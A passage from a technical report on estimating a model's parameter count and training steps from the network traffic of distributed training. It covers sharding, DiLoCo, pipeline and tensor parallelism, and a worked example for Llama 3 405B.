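| Plain data parallelism, one all-reduce | 2M | 2M | 2M |
| Stage 2, reduce-scatter each time | 2M | 5M | 9M |
| Full sharding, one reduce-scatter | 3M | 9M | 17M |
| Full sharding, reduce-scatter each time | 3M | 12M | 24M |

This is a much bigger source of error than the choice between stages. If the small run used full sharding with eight micro-batches and a reduce-scatter for each, every chip would send 47.5 GB per step. An inspector who assumed a multiple of 3 would conclude that the model had about 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.

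Storing full gradients on each chip lowers the multiple but takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 200 GB for a model with 100 billion parameters. That defeats much of the purpose of sharding, so the highest multiples are plausible for large models on chips with little spare memory.

Micro-batches also let the number of chips affect the count indirectly. Suppose the developer spread the same million-token batch over 800 chips instead of 100. Each chip would then have 1,250 tokens, which it could process in one micro-batch of the same size as before, and the multiple would drop from 24 to 3. But if the developer also made the batch eight times larger, the multiple would return to 24, because the count depends on the number of tokens per chip.

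### Keeping parameters between passes

If a chip has enough memory, it can keep the parameters after the forward pass and skip the second gather. With one micro-batch, this lowers the multiple from 3 to 2. Because the parameters don't change until the update, the chip could also keep them for the whole step and gather them only once, however many micro-batches there are.

A compromise is to keep one extra copy of the parameters per machine, divided among its chips. *ZeRO++* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) does this, so the backward gather takes place inside each machine, where the links are faster. It also compresses the parameters for the forward gather to 1 byte each and the gradients to half a byte. Together, these changes cut the traffic between machines to a quarter. *FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stores the extra copy in the machine's ordinary memory instead of on the chips,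 and calculates that the extra copy alone cuts the traffic between machines by a third.

The saving a counter would register depends on which links it covers. With eight chips per machine, the backward gather still sends 7/8 × M per chip over the internal links. On 1,024 chips without compression, the total per chip would be 2.87 × M, only 4 percent less than under ordinary full sharding.

### Hybrid sharding

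In a very large cluster, gathering parameters from every other chip is slow because the delays add up. Developers can instead shard the model within smaller groups of chips, so that each group holds a complete copy and gathers parameters only from its own chips. *DHEN* introduced this method, hybrid sharding, at Meta in 2022. After the reduce-scatter within each group, chips that hold the same shard in different groups run an all-reduce on its gradients.

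With f chips in each group and g groups,

bytes sent per chip = 3(f − 1)/f × M + 2(g − 1)/g × M/f

The first term is the traffic from full sharding within a group. The second is the traffic from an ordinary all-reduce among g chips over 1/f of the gradients. For 128 groups of eight chips, the total is 2.625M + 0.248M = 2.87M. With full sharding across all 1,024 chips, it would be 2.997M.

*DHEN* (2022) puts the traffic at 1.125 times that of full sharding because of the added all-reduce. The formula gives a slight decrease, since a gather among only eight chips sends 7/8 × M rather than M. The multiple stays near 3 in both cases.

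The difference on the links between machines is larger, though probably not as large as Zhao and colleagues suggest. Their formulas give about 0.25M per chip for hybrid sharding with eight-chip groups and 3M for full sharding, but they get 3M by counting every byte as if it left the machine. In a ring that passes through all eight chips of a machine before moving to the next, only one transfer in eight leaves the machine, so the average for full sharding is closer to 0.375M per chip.

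Groups can also span many machines. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports that throughput in a language-model run with full sharding fell from 5,500 tokens per second on 16 machines to 4,267 on 60. The developers then split the 60 machines into six groups of ten, which raised throughput by 26.5 percent to 5,400. If each machine had eight chips, the formula gives 2.98M per chip for this hybrid version and 2.99M for full sharding, so the switch would barely have changed the bytes per step.

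### Number formats, padding and other optimizers

The multiples so far apply when parameters and gradients take up the same number of bytes. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup with FSDP2, the current version of FSDP, in which the chips gather parameters at 2 bytes each but convert the gradients to 4 bytes before the reduce-scatter to limit rounding error. A chip then sends about 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 bytes per parameter. M counts gradient bytes, so it is 4 bytes per parameter and the multiple is 2. An inspector who assumed 2-byte values throughout would expect 6 bytes per parameter and overestimate the model's size by a third.

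FSDP2 also splits each table of parameters by rows and pads it so that every chip gets an equal number of rows. A table with 8,192 rows gives each of 1,024 chips exactly eight. With 1,000 chips, each needs nine, and the padding raises the traffic for that table by 10 percent. This is a small exception to the rule that the number of chips doesn't matter, but the effect depends on whether the rows divide evenly among the chips and doesn't grow steadily with the cluster.

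The same paper proposes a faster all-gather in which a chip sends its piece to the switch once and the switch copies it to the other chips in the machine. In a gather among eight chips, each would send M/8 instead of 7M/8. Each chip would still receive the other seven pieces, so counting incoming bytes would give a better estimate of the model's size than counting outgoing bytes.

Some developers have replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists as in use for the Kimi, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM models. Adam updates each parameter separately, so a chip can easily work on its own share. Muon transforms whole tables at once, which a chip with only some of the rows generally can't do alone. Systems that reassemble the tables for the update may therefore send extra bytes. One additional all-gather of a full gradient list would add another M.

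### Measured traffic by stage

Papers derive the traffic at each ZeRO stage more often than they measure it. For example, *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) independently derives the multiple of 3 but checks it against the ZeRO paper's figures and does not test it on hardware.

The most direct test is *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024). Anthony, Michalowicz and colleagues trained models with 19 million, 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips. They logged the communication in plain data parallelism and all three ZeRO stages and compared it with the formulas 2(r − 1)/r and 3(r − 1)/r. They write that the prediction "aligns well" with the observed volume for every model size and method, except for the 13-billion-parameter model under plain data parallelism,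 which ran out of memory. They show the comparison in a chart but don't quantify the error.

In a separate test with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Anthony and colleagues increased the length of the training texts from 512 to 4,096 tokens, and the all-gather volume stayed the same. This supports the claim that the volume depends on the parameters and not on the text. However, the measurements came from the training software's own log of its communication calls, so they confirm which operations run and how much data they handle, but are weaker evidence of what a counter on the physical links would record.

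Park and colleagues measured traffic between two machines with eight NVIDIA A40s each. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones, so there were hardly any gradients to send. Stage 3 still gathered the whole model twice per step, with 110.25 GB in the forward pass and 103.48 GB in the backward pass. The two gathers should be equal, but they differed by about 6 percent. Keeping an extra copy of the parameters in each machine cut the backward pass's traffic between machines to 0.1 GB, as the theory predicts.

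Sharding also makes a counter more informative when a run uses LoRA. Under plain data parallelism, the chips would exchange gradients only for the new parameters. In one example from the paper, these are 13 million out of 6.7 billion parameters, so the count would reveal almost nothing about the size of the full model.

In *ZeRO from Scratch* (Stanford, 2026), Zhao and Adkins wrote their own versions of the three stages and ran them on a server with 16 NVIDIA RTX 4090s. Memory per chip for parameters, gradients and optimizer data fell from 2,736 MB in plain data parallelism to 812 MB in stage 1, 492 MB in stage 2 and 171 MB in stage 3. The figures for the three stages match the 16-byte formula to within a megabyte. Zhao and Adkins also recorded communication volume but published only memory and speed results, so the experiment doesn't test the multiples of 2 and 3.

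Stage 3 was the fastest at every network speed that Zhao and Adkins tried, including the slowest, although it should send the most data per micro-batch. They attribute this partly to the memory it saves, which makes room for larger micro-batches. An inspector who has to guess which stage a developer used therefore has no reason to assume stage 1 or 2 just because the network is slow.

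## Converting a byte count into a parameter count

When every chip handles the whole model, a chip sends m × P × s bytes per step. Here m is the traffic multiple, which is about 2 for an all-reduce and about 3 for full sharding with one micro-batch. An inspector with a byte count can turn this around to get the number of parameters:

P = bytes sent per step ÷ (m × s)

In the small run from the first section, 100 chips train a model with 1 billion parameters, and each chip sends 3.96 GB per step. With m = 2 and 2 bytes per gradient, the formula gives 0.99 billion parameters. The estimate is 1 percent low because the exact multiple for a ring of 100 chips is 1.98. An inspector who doesn't know the number of chips can still use 2. The estimate would be 12.5 percent low with 8 chips and 0.1 percent low with 1,000.

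Finding the right number of bytes to divide is harder than the division itself, because it requires knowing where one training step ends and the next begins.

### What a running total reveals

The simplest byte counter shows a single number, the bytes sent since the run began. Dividing that number by m × s gives P × K, the parameters multiplied by the steps. By the end of the small run, each chip has sent 79.2 TB, which gives a product of about 2 × 10^13. Many combinations of model size and run length have the same product:

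| Parameters | Steps | Sent per chip per step | Sent per chip in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 200,000 | 0.396 GB | 79.2 TB |
| 1 billion | 20,000 | 3.96 GB | 79.2 TB |
| 10 billion | 2,000 | 39.6 GB | 79.2 TB |

So a large model trained briefly looks the same as a small one trained for a long time. The chip's memory rules out some combinations. Under plain data parallelism, a chip needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a chip with 80 GB, such as NVIDIA's H100, can't train a model with more than 5 billion parameters. That would eliminate the last row of the table. But with full sharding, each chip stores only a small part of the model, so this limit doesn't apply.

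### Finding the steps in the traffic

If the counter also records times, the inspector can separate P from K when the traffic repeats with each step. Under plain data parallelism it does, because the chips exchange gradients in one burst per step and send little in between. The inspector can add up the bytes in one burst to get P and count the bursts to get K.

Borzyk (2026), in *Understanding LLM Communication*, traced this pattern on four chips training a small GPT-style model for ten steps. All four chips sent data in short bursts at the end of each step, with long quiet stretches between bursts. The chips ran 220 all-reduces in total, or five to six per chip per step, so each burst contained several operations. The number of operations was the same on a machine with slow PCIe connections as on one with fast NVLink, so the wiring affected how long a burst lasted but not what it contained.

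Timing also lets an inspector exclude traffic unrelated to the steps. In Borzyk's run, a tenth of the logged data came from broadcasts, in which one chip sends the same data to all the others. Borzyk attributes them mainly to setting up the run. In a very short run, set-up traffic could noticeably distort an estimate based on the total alone. If the same amount occurred once in a run of 20,000 steps, it would be less than 0.01 percent of the total.

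Avesani and colleagues captured network packets outside the chips and found the bursts in that traffic. They trained GPT-2 on up to seven machines with one chip each, connected at 10 gigabits per second. With seven chips, a step took 1.39 seconds, including 0.34 seconds for the gradient exchange. A counter would need several readings per second to separate such bursts.

The length of a burst is a poor substitute for a byte count. With two chips, the exchange took 0.17 seconds, in which a link of that speed can carry at most 213 MB, but the formula gives 256 MB for a model with 128 million parameters and 2-byte gradients. The published time may leave out part of the exchange that took place during the backward pass, since many training programs start sending the first gradients while the chip is still computing the rest.

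Training steps are harder to identify under full sharding. The chips gather the parameters for each group of layers just before they need them, so they send data throughout the forward and backward passes, and each short burst corresponds to a group of layers rather than a step. The inspector would have to look for a longer cycle, perhaps by finding the pause while the chips update the parameters.

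Traffic also repeats with each micro-batch, which can help the inspector. In the earlier example of full sharding with eight micro-batches and a reduce-scatter after each, every chip sent 47.5 GB per step, or 5.94 GB per micro-batch. Dividing 5.94 GB by 3 × 2 bytes gives the correct 0.99 billion parameters, so an inspector who mistook a micro-batch for a step would still get P right, but K would be eight times too high. If the chips ran only one reduce-scatter at the end of the step, most cycles would contain 2M instead of 3M, and the estimate of P would be a third too low.

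### One reading, from 0.85 to 6 billion parameters

Suppose that a counter shows 12 GB per step, and that the inspector has identified the steps correctly and knows that each has one micro-batch. The number of parameters still depends on the multiple and the number format:

| Bytes per value (s) | m = 2 (all-reduce) | m = 3 (full sharding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 billion | 4 billion |
| 2 | 3 billion | 2 billion |
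| 4 | 1.5 billion | 1 billion |

The largest estimate is six times the smallest. The mixed formats in the FSDP2 setup described earlier total 8 bytes per parameter, which gives an estimate of 1.5 billion parameters.

The timing of the traffic may show which column applies. In plain data parallelism, the chips have no gradients to send during the forward pass, which is about a third of each step's arithmetic. Under full sharding, they send data in both passes. A long pause in traffic during every step therefore points to a multiple of 2. The lack of such a pause is weaker evidence for a multiple of 3, because software for ZeRO stages 1 and 2 can delay gathering new parameters until the next forward pass.

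The number format is harder to infer from traffic, because a model with 3 billion 2-byte gradients sends as many bytes as one with 1.5 billion 4-byte gradients. Rounding error makes one byte per gradient less likely than two or four, though ZeRO++ shows that developers can compress at least some of the exchange to one byte. If the inspector can rule out one byte, the range in the table shrinks to between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

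These estimates treat every counted byte as part of a parameter or gradient, but some of the traffic is overhead. The communication library adds some of it. Hu and colleagues describe three protocols in NCCL, which differ in how the receiving chip learns that data has arrived. Two of them send flags along with the data:

| Protocol | Data and flags | Extra bytes | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
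| Simple | Large chunks without such flags | Almost none | Nearly all |
| LL128 | 8 bytes of flags per 120 of data | 6.7 percent | About 95 percent |
| LL | 4 bytes of flags per 4 of data | 100 percent | 25 to 50 percent |

With LL, only 6 GB of the 12 GB would be data, and every estimate in the table would halve. But LL is so slow for large messages that NCCL normally reserves it for small ones, and a developer would have little reason to force NCCL to use it for gradients. NCCL typically uses Simple for large messages. LL128 is also mainly for smaller messages, but it wastes so little bandwidth that an inspector can't rule it out as easily.

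The links add packet headers, error checks and other control data. Avesani and colleagues put this overhead at a few percent for large transfers between machines, if the network cards can access memory directly, and at roughly 5 to 10 percent on PCIe. They give no figure for NVLink because its low-level design is proprietary. Resending lost packets would also raise the count. A counter might leave out some of this overhead if it counts only the data that the chip sends to the link, rather than everything that passes over the wire.

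If both LL128 and a 10 percent PCIe overhead applied, about 10.2 GB of the 12 GB would be data, and the lowest estimate would fall from 1 billion to 0.85 billion parameters, making the full range 0.85 to 6 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the multiple and the number format. An inspector who learned both from the developer's training software could narrow the range to about 15 percent.

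Two techniques can lower the multiple further. If network switches add up the gradients, as NVIDIA's SHARP technology allows, each chip sends its list only about once, so m is close to 1. Developers can also compress gradients before sending them, using methods such as QSGD and Deep Gradient Compression, both of which *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) cites.

### Which links the counter covers

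A chip usually has fast links to other chips in its machine and a slower path to the rest of the cluster. The formula needs the total traffic across both. In the two-level, or hierarchical, all-reduce described earlier, with 128 machines of eight chips, a chip sends 1.75M inside its machine and only about 0.25M outside.

The table shows what different counters would register in such a cluster if the model had 1 billion parameters and 2-byte gradients. The last column gives the parameter count an inspector would estimate by always assuming a multiple of 2.

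| Links covered | Bytes per step | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All of one chip's links | 4.00 GB | 1.00 billion |
| One chip's links inside the machine | 3.50 GB | 0.88 billion |
| One chip's path to other machines | 0.50 GB | 0.12 billion |
| All eight chips' paths to other machines | 3.97 GB | 0.99 billion |

A counter on one chip's outside path gives an estimate that is one-eighth of the true parameter count. The inspector can correct this by multiplying by the number of chips in the machine, which is easy to find out. A meter covering all of a machine's outside traffic needs no correction, because the machine behaves like one of 128 large chips in an all-reduce.

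The eightfold correction applies only to this arrangement. In a single ring through all 1,024 chips, seven of the eight chips in a machine would send nothing outside it, and the eighth would send nearly 2M. As with trees, NCCL's parallel channels probably make the actual split more even.

In other layouts, most of the traffic leaves the machine. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed a training run of the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 2,048 H100s, in machines of eight. Operations among chips that were each in a different machine made up 70.4 percent of the logged bytes, and operations inside a single machine made up the other 29.6 percent. The developers had divided the model among chips, so each chip added up gradients only with chips in other machines.

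A link's name can also be misleading about where its data goes. Hu and colleagues found that in some machines with two processors, NCCL sends data between chips in the same machine through two network cards, so a meter on the cards would count traffic that never reaches another machine. A PCIe counter would also count the data that the chip exchanges with the machine's processors and storage, because it travels over the same connection. Mixed traffic is less of a concern at the cluster level. According to Avesani and colleagues, training text and saved copies of the model normally travel over a separate network from the gradients.

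An inspector might use the communication library's log instead of a hardware counter, but the sizes in a log are not necessarily bytes sent. When Borzyk switched the four-chip run from plain data parallelism to ZeRO stage 1, the log showed 1.43 GB of reduce-scatters in place of 5.72 GB of all-reduces. The ratio is exactly four, the number of chips, so the log probably recorded the whole list for each all-reduce and only one chip's piece for each reduce-scatter. Borzyk interprets the drop as a saving from sharding, but a reduce-scatter sends half as much over the links as an all-reduce, not a quarter. Logs can also be incomplete. Jia and colleagues note that NVIDIA's logging tool, NCCL Inspector, records only a sample of operations, so the logged total varied from run to run for reasons unrelated to the training.

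### A measured run on four chips

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tests whether traffic recorded between two machines, each with two NVIDIA A100s, can distinguish training from inference. In one experiment, all four chips trained Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with about 8 billion parameters, under full sharding. The machines exchanged more than 10 TB at a steady rate of about 2 GB per second.

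The formula gives a similar figure. At 2 bytes per value, M is 16 GB. Full sharding takes three ring operations per step. With four chips, each chip sends three quarters of M in each operation, or 36 GB per step. If the ring passes through both chips in one machine before moving to the other machine, only one chip in each machine sends data outside it. Each machine therefore sends the other 36 GB per step, or 14.4 TB over 400 steps.

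This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Parameters and gradients both take up 2 bytes per value. With 4-byte gradients, the total would be 19.2 TB.
- Each step has one micro-batch, and the chips gather the parameters again for the backward pass.
- The data follows a ring that leaves each machine once, and overhead is negligible.
- The run lasted 400 steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give this number for another training run with the same model, and it may not apply to this one.
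- The measured total is what one machine sent. For both machines together, the formula would give 28.8 TB.

The formula's 14.4 TB is consistent with "more than 10 TB", so it gets the order of magnitude right. But the comparison can't confirm the multiple of 3, because a multiple of 2 would give 9.6 TB, and a modest increase in the number of steps would bring that above 10 TB.

No one could have counted the steps from the recorded traffic either. At 2 GB per second, sending 36 GB takes 18 seconds, and the monitoring software took a reading only every 15 seconds. With roughly one reading per step, the traffic appeared as a flat line. Sarbakysh and Moskvin attribute this to the low sampling rate and expect the true signal was a series of spikes. The hardware counters could have shown more detail, but the authors used standard monitoring software and found that millisecond-scale readings would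 have required a custom system.

### Training with infrequent synchronization

So far, the chips have exchanged gradients at every step. Some developers synchronize much less often, usually to combine chips in different places over slow connections. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each chip or group of chips, called a worker, trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 or 500 steps. The workers then average their parameter changes since the last synchronization, apply the average to a common copy, and continue from there. The list of changes has one entry per parameter, like a list of gradients.

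The copies diverge between synchronizations, so the result differs from that of ordinary data parallelism, and synchronizing too rarely makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight workers, each with one A100. At 2 bytes per value and 100 megabits per second, a single all-reduce for this model would take seven minutes, so synchronizing at every step would be impractical.

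| Steps between synchronizations | Chip utilization at 100 megabits per second | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 percent | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74 percent | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85 percent | 28.17 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. These figures are for training on 10 billion tokens. Longer intervals kept the chips busier but made the model worse. Researchers are also adapting the method for larger runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) aims to make it robust, and cites a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet.

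To an inspector, a burst now marks a synchronization, and hundreds of steps may pass between bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, treating each machine as a worker and synchronizing every 500 steps. Traffic between the machines fell to about 100 GB and came in occasional spikes instead of a steady stream.

In an all-reduce between two machines, each sends M bytes. At 2 bytes per value, M is 16 GB, so 100 GB corresponds to about six synchronizations, and the run would have had roughly 3,000 steps. At 4 bytes per value, M is 32 GB, so 100 GB corresponds to about three synchronizations and roughly 1,500 steps. An inspector who mistook each burst for a step would count between three and six steps.

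The two totals therefore also probably come from runs of different lengths, so the hundredfold difference between them understates how much DiLoCo reduces traffic. Over 500 steps, each machine would send 18 TB with full sharding and 16 or 32 GB with DiLoCo, a reduction by a factor of about 560 to 1,100.

A single burst still reveals the size of the model. *AutoLoCo* (2026) includes a DiLoCo run in which eight workers trained a 215-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps and synchronized 100 times, each time with a full set of 2-byte values. In a ring, each worker would send about 753 MB per synchronization, and the formula would give the right number of parameters with the exact multiple for eight workers, 1.75. But each worker would send only 75 GB over the whole run. An inspector who divided that total by 50,000, assuming an exchange at every step, would conclude that the model had 430,000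 parameters, 500 times too few.

If a worker has several chips, the steps may still be visible on the links between them. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DiLoCo run, the two chips in each machine still used full sharding between themselves at every step. By the formula, each chip would send its neighbour 24 GB per step at 2 bytes per value. A counter on the chip's internal connection would therefore register traffic at every step, while one on the outside network would register it once every 500 steps.

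## When the model is split across chips

The conversion from bytes to parameters assumes that every chip works on the whole model, even if it first gathers most of the parameters from other chips. With the largest models, developers usually divide the computation as well, so each chip works on only part of the model. A chip's gradient traffic then reveals only the size of its part, and the same counter may also record a lot of non-gradient traffic.

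### Pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which every layer transforms and passes on. The length of the list is the model's width. When chips share a model, they have to exchange these lists, which are called activations.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One chip might hold layers 1 to 20 and a second chip layers 21 to 40. In the forward pass, the first chip sends its activations to the second, and in the backward pass, the second sends back the same number of error signals.

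Tensor parallelism splits each layer's tables of parameters across chips. Each chip multiplies the activations by its own part of a table, and the chips then sum the resulting partial activations with an all-reduce, the same operation they use to sum gradients.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Experts are interchangeable blocks of parameters, and many of the model's layers contain a large number of them. A small router picks a few experts for each token, and a chip processing that token sends its activations to the chips that hold those experts and gets the results back.

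| Method | What it divides | What chips send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients, and parameters if sharded | Usually once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Layers | Activations, to neighbouring stages | For each micro-batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Tables within layers | Activations, by all-reduce | Several times per layer |
| Expert parallelism | Experts | Activations, to the chosen experts | Several times per layer with experts |

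### A counter gives the size of a shard

Suppose that pipeline and tensor parallelism divide a dense model evenly among q chips. Each chip has gradients for P/q parameters, and it adds them up only with the chips that have the same part in other copies of the model. A cluster of n chips contains n/q copies, which is also the group size r for the gradient exchange. So

gradient traffic per chip per step ≈ m × M/q

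In the small run from the first section, splitting the model into four parts leaves 25 copies on the 100 chips. Each chip would send 0.96 GB per step instead of 3.96 GB, and an inspector who assumed an undivided model would estimate 0.24 billion parameters instead of 1 billion. Dividing each copy among more chips would reduce the amount each chip sends in proportion, while adding more copies would hardly change it.

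To get from the shard to the model, the inspector has to know q, which is itself a number of chips. The same shard of 3.16 billion parameters could belong to very different models:

| Chips per copy (q) | Parameters in the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 billion |
| 8 | 25 billion |
| 128 | 405 billion |
| 1,024 | 3.2 trillion |

The tensor-parallel part of q is fairly easy to guess. Tensor parallelism needs such fast links that developers usually keep it inside one machine, so it rarely divides a layer more than eight ways when a machine has eight chips. The number of pipeline stages is harder to guess. Detailed timing might show that a chip handles eight layers, but it wouldn't show how many other chips handle the rest.

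### Activation traffic grows with the text

Let T be the number of tokens that pass through one copy of the model in a step, d the model's width and s the bytes per value. A full set of activations at one point in the model takes T × d × s bytes.

Avesani and colleagues count four all-reduces per layer under tensor parallelism, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The two in each pass come from the layer's two main parts, attention and the feed-forward block. If t chips share each layer and a chip handles L layers, ring all-reduces make it send

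4 × L × 2(t − 1)/t × T × d × s

bytes per step. In a simple pipeline without tensor parallelism, a chip in a middle stage sends one set of activations forward and one set of error signals back, or

2 × T × d × s

bytes per step.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in either formula. Larger models tend to be wider and have more layers, so the traffic is somewhat related to size, but doubling the text doubles the traffic even if the model stays the same. When Anthony and colleagues doubled the length of the training texts for their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the traffic from pipeline and tensor parallelism roughly doubled, while the all-gather volume stayed constant.

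Their formula has six all-reduces per layer because they assume that the chips repeat the forward pass to save memory. They also measured more traffic under tensor parallelism than the formula predicted, and they suspect that the training software caused the excess. An inspector who used a formula to subtract activation traffic would therefore need to know the software's settings, and the result might still be inaccurate.

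The amount to subtract is usually large. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × d² parameters. If gradients and activations use the same number of bytes per value, the ratio of tensor-parallel traffic to gradient traffic under a plain all-reduce is roughly

(t − 1) × T ÷ (3 × d)

For a model with a width of 16,384 and eight chips per layer, the two are equal at about 7,000 tokens per step, which is less than one long training text. In a large run, each copy of the model processes many such texts per step, so most of the bytes are activations.

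The timing of the traffic also depends on how the training is split. In Avesani and colleagues' GPT-2-sized example, the activations for 32 texts take up 50 MB. Tensor parallelism on eight chips would require an all-reduce of that size every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. A simple pipeline would send the same 50 MB across each boundary between stages once per pass, with the forward pass taking about 240 milliseconds and the backward pass about 480. Data parallelism would need only one exchange per step, of 256 MB of gradients.

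### Llama 3 405B

Meta has published enough about its 405-billion-parameter model for us to estimate what a counter would have registered. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists configurations with 8,192 and 16,384 NVIDIA H100s. In both, eight chips in the same machine share each layer and the pipeline has 16 stages, so q is 8 × 16 = 128. The larger configuration has 128 copies of the model instead of 64, but the batch stays at about 16.8 million tokens.

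Each chip has 3.16 billion parameters on average (405 billion ÷ 128). The chips reduce-scatter the gradients at 4 bytes per value. They keep the parameters after the forward pass, so they gather them only once per step. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes 2-byte values as the standard format for communication in these runs, with 4 bytes as an exception for gradients.

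| Per chip and step | 8,192 chips | 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model (r) | 64 | 128 |
| Gradients sent, 4 bytes per value | 12.46 GB | 12.56 GB |
| Parameters sent, 2 bytes per value | 6.23 GB | 6.28 GB |
| Total | 18.69 GB | 18.84 GB |

Doubling the cluster adds 0.8 percent to a chip's traffic. The chip's position in the pipeline makes a bigger difference. The first and last stages each have seven layers and a vocabulary table, while the others have eight layers, so chips at the ends have about 4 percent fewer parameters than those in the middle.

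An inspector who assumed an undivided model, a multiple of 2 and 2-byte values would divide 18.7 GB by 4 and estimate 4.7 billion parameters. That is 86 times too low, and less than the 8 billion parameters of the smallest model in the Llama 3 family. Knowing the number formats would make the estimate worse, because dividing by the correct 6 bytes per parameter gives 3.1 billion. That figure is accurate for the shard but 130 times too low for the model.

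Chu and colleagues explain that Meta chose a pipeline over full sharding because, with so many chips and a fixed batch, each copy of the model would have had too little text to process while it waited for parameters to arrive. Full sharding on top of the pipeline would also have slowed the pipeline's transfers, which use the same network. If other developers make the same choice, an inspector who knows a model is split this way should expect one reduce-scatter and one all-gather per step, not the three operations of full sharding.

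### Separating Llama's gradients from its activations

Gradients would have been a small part of the data Llama's chips sent. With 8,192 chips, each copy of the model processed 32 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, or 262,144 tokens. At 2 bytes per value and a width of 16,384, a full set of activations takes up 8.6 GB. A chip with eight layers would send 481 GB for the four all-reduces per layer.

Llama's pipeline also sends more data than a simple pipeline, because each chip holds eight separate layers from different parts of the model and passes the activations on after each layer. If each of the eight chips in a machine sends an eighth of the activations, a chip makes 16 such transfers for every text and sends 17.2 GB per step. With 16,384 chips, each copy of the model processes half as many texts, so both kinds of activation traffic fall by half.

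| Traffic per chip and step | Links | 8,192 chips | 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and parameters | Network | 18.7 GB | 18.8 GB |
| Pipeline | Network | 17.2 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Inside the machine | 481 GB | 241 GB |
| Total | Both | 517 GB | 268 GB |

These activation figures are estimates from the published configuration. They are consistent with Chu and colleagues' remark that data parallelism and pipeline parallelism generate comparable volumes of traffic.

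If the inspector had only the total, the naive formula would give 129 billion parameters for the smaller cluster and 67 billion for the larger one, although the model is the same. The total changes with the number of chips here only because Meta kept the batch size constant. If Meta had doubled the batch size along with the number of chips, the total would have stayed almost the same.

Most of the activation traffic uses a different type of link from the gradients, so it can be measured separately. Tensor-parallel traffic stays on the fast links inside each machine, while gradients always leave the machine because no two of its chips have the same part of the model. A counter on the chip's network connection would register 35.9 GB in the smaller cluster, about half of it gradients and parameters.

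Timing alone doesn't separate the rest, because Llama's software sends gradients and parameters while the chips are computing. Only the first all-gather and the last reduce-scatter of a step don't overlap with computation. An inspector who looked for a single burst of gradients at the end of each step, as in plain data parallelism, might see only one layer's gradients.

The size of the transfers would help more. If a micro-batch is one text, each pipeline transfer is about 34 MB, while the gradients for one layer are 1.6 GB per chip. On Llama's network, at 50 GB per second per chip, the pipeline transfer would take about 0.7 milliseconds and the gradients about 31. At the reported computing speed, a step in the smaller cluster takes about 12 seconds, including less than one second to send 35.9 GB. The network would therefore have enough quiet time for a counter with millisecond readings to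 distinguish short pipeline transfers from long gradient transfers. A counter with one reading every 15 seconds, like the monitoring software in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, would be too slow.

A change in the batch would also let the inspector separate the two. If the inspector knew that the tokens per copy had halved between the two configurations, the drop in network traffic from 35.9 to 27.4 GB would imply that the token-dependent part was 17 GB before the change. The remaining 19 GB would be close to the true gradient and parameter traffic.

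Meta later trained the model on longer texts, with 16,384 chips and a nominal data-parallel size of only 8. The software divided each text among 16 chips, which is called context parallelism. Chu and colleagues point out that these chips still have the same parameters and take part in the same gradient exchange. Each exchange therefore still involved 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and the gradient traffic didn't change. Context parallelism does add traffic for attention, about as much as the pipeline does.

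### Stored and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, gradient traffic depends on the number of stored parameters, because an expert that processed only a few tokens in a step still has one gradient per parameter. The compute formula counts only active parameters, so even a perfect estimate of the stored parameters would be the wrong figure to use in it.

*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) shows this on a small scale. Its models have four, eight or sixteen experts per layer and use two for each token. Every chip has a copy of all the parameters. The traffic figures below assume 2-byte gradients and a multiple of 2.

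| Experts per layer | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Sent per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 293 million | About 180 million | 1.2 GB |
| 8 | 520 million | About 180 million | 2.1 GB |
| 16 | 973 million | About 180 million | 3.9 GB |

All three models process 262,144 tokens per step, so they need about the same amount of arithmetic. The counter would more than triple.

The gap between stored and active parameters is much wider in large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published parameters, stores 671 billion and uses 37 billion per token, a ratio of 18 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The larger version of its successor stores 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion, a ratio of 33, and the smaller version stores 284 billion and uses 13 billion, a ratio of 22 (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). An inspector who put stored parameters into the compute formula would overestimate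 compute by these factors.

### Where the experts are

The experts in large mixture-of-experts models are also divided among chips. The counter's reading then depends on how many copies of each expert exist, because a chip exchanges an expert's gradients only with other chips that have the same expert. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes NVIDIA's software for such models, which has a separate setting for this, called expert data parallelism.

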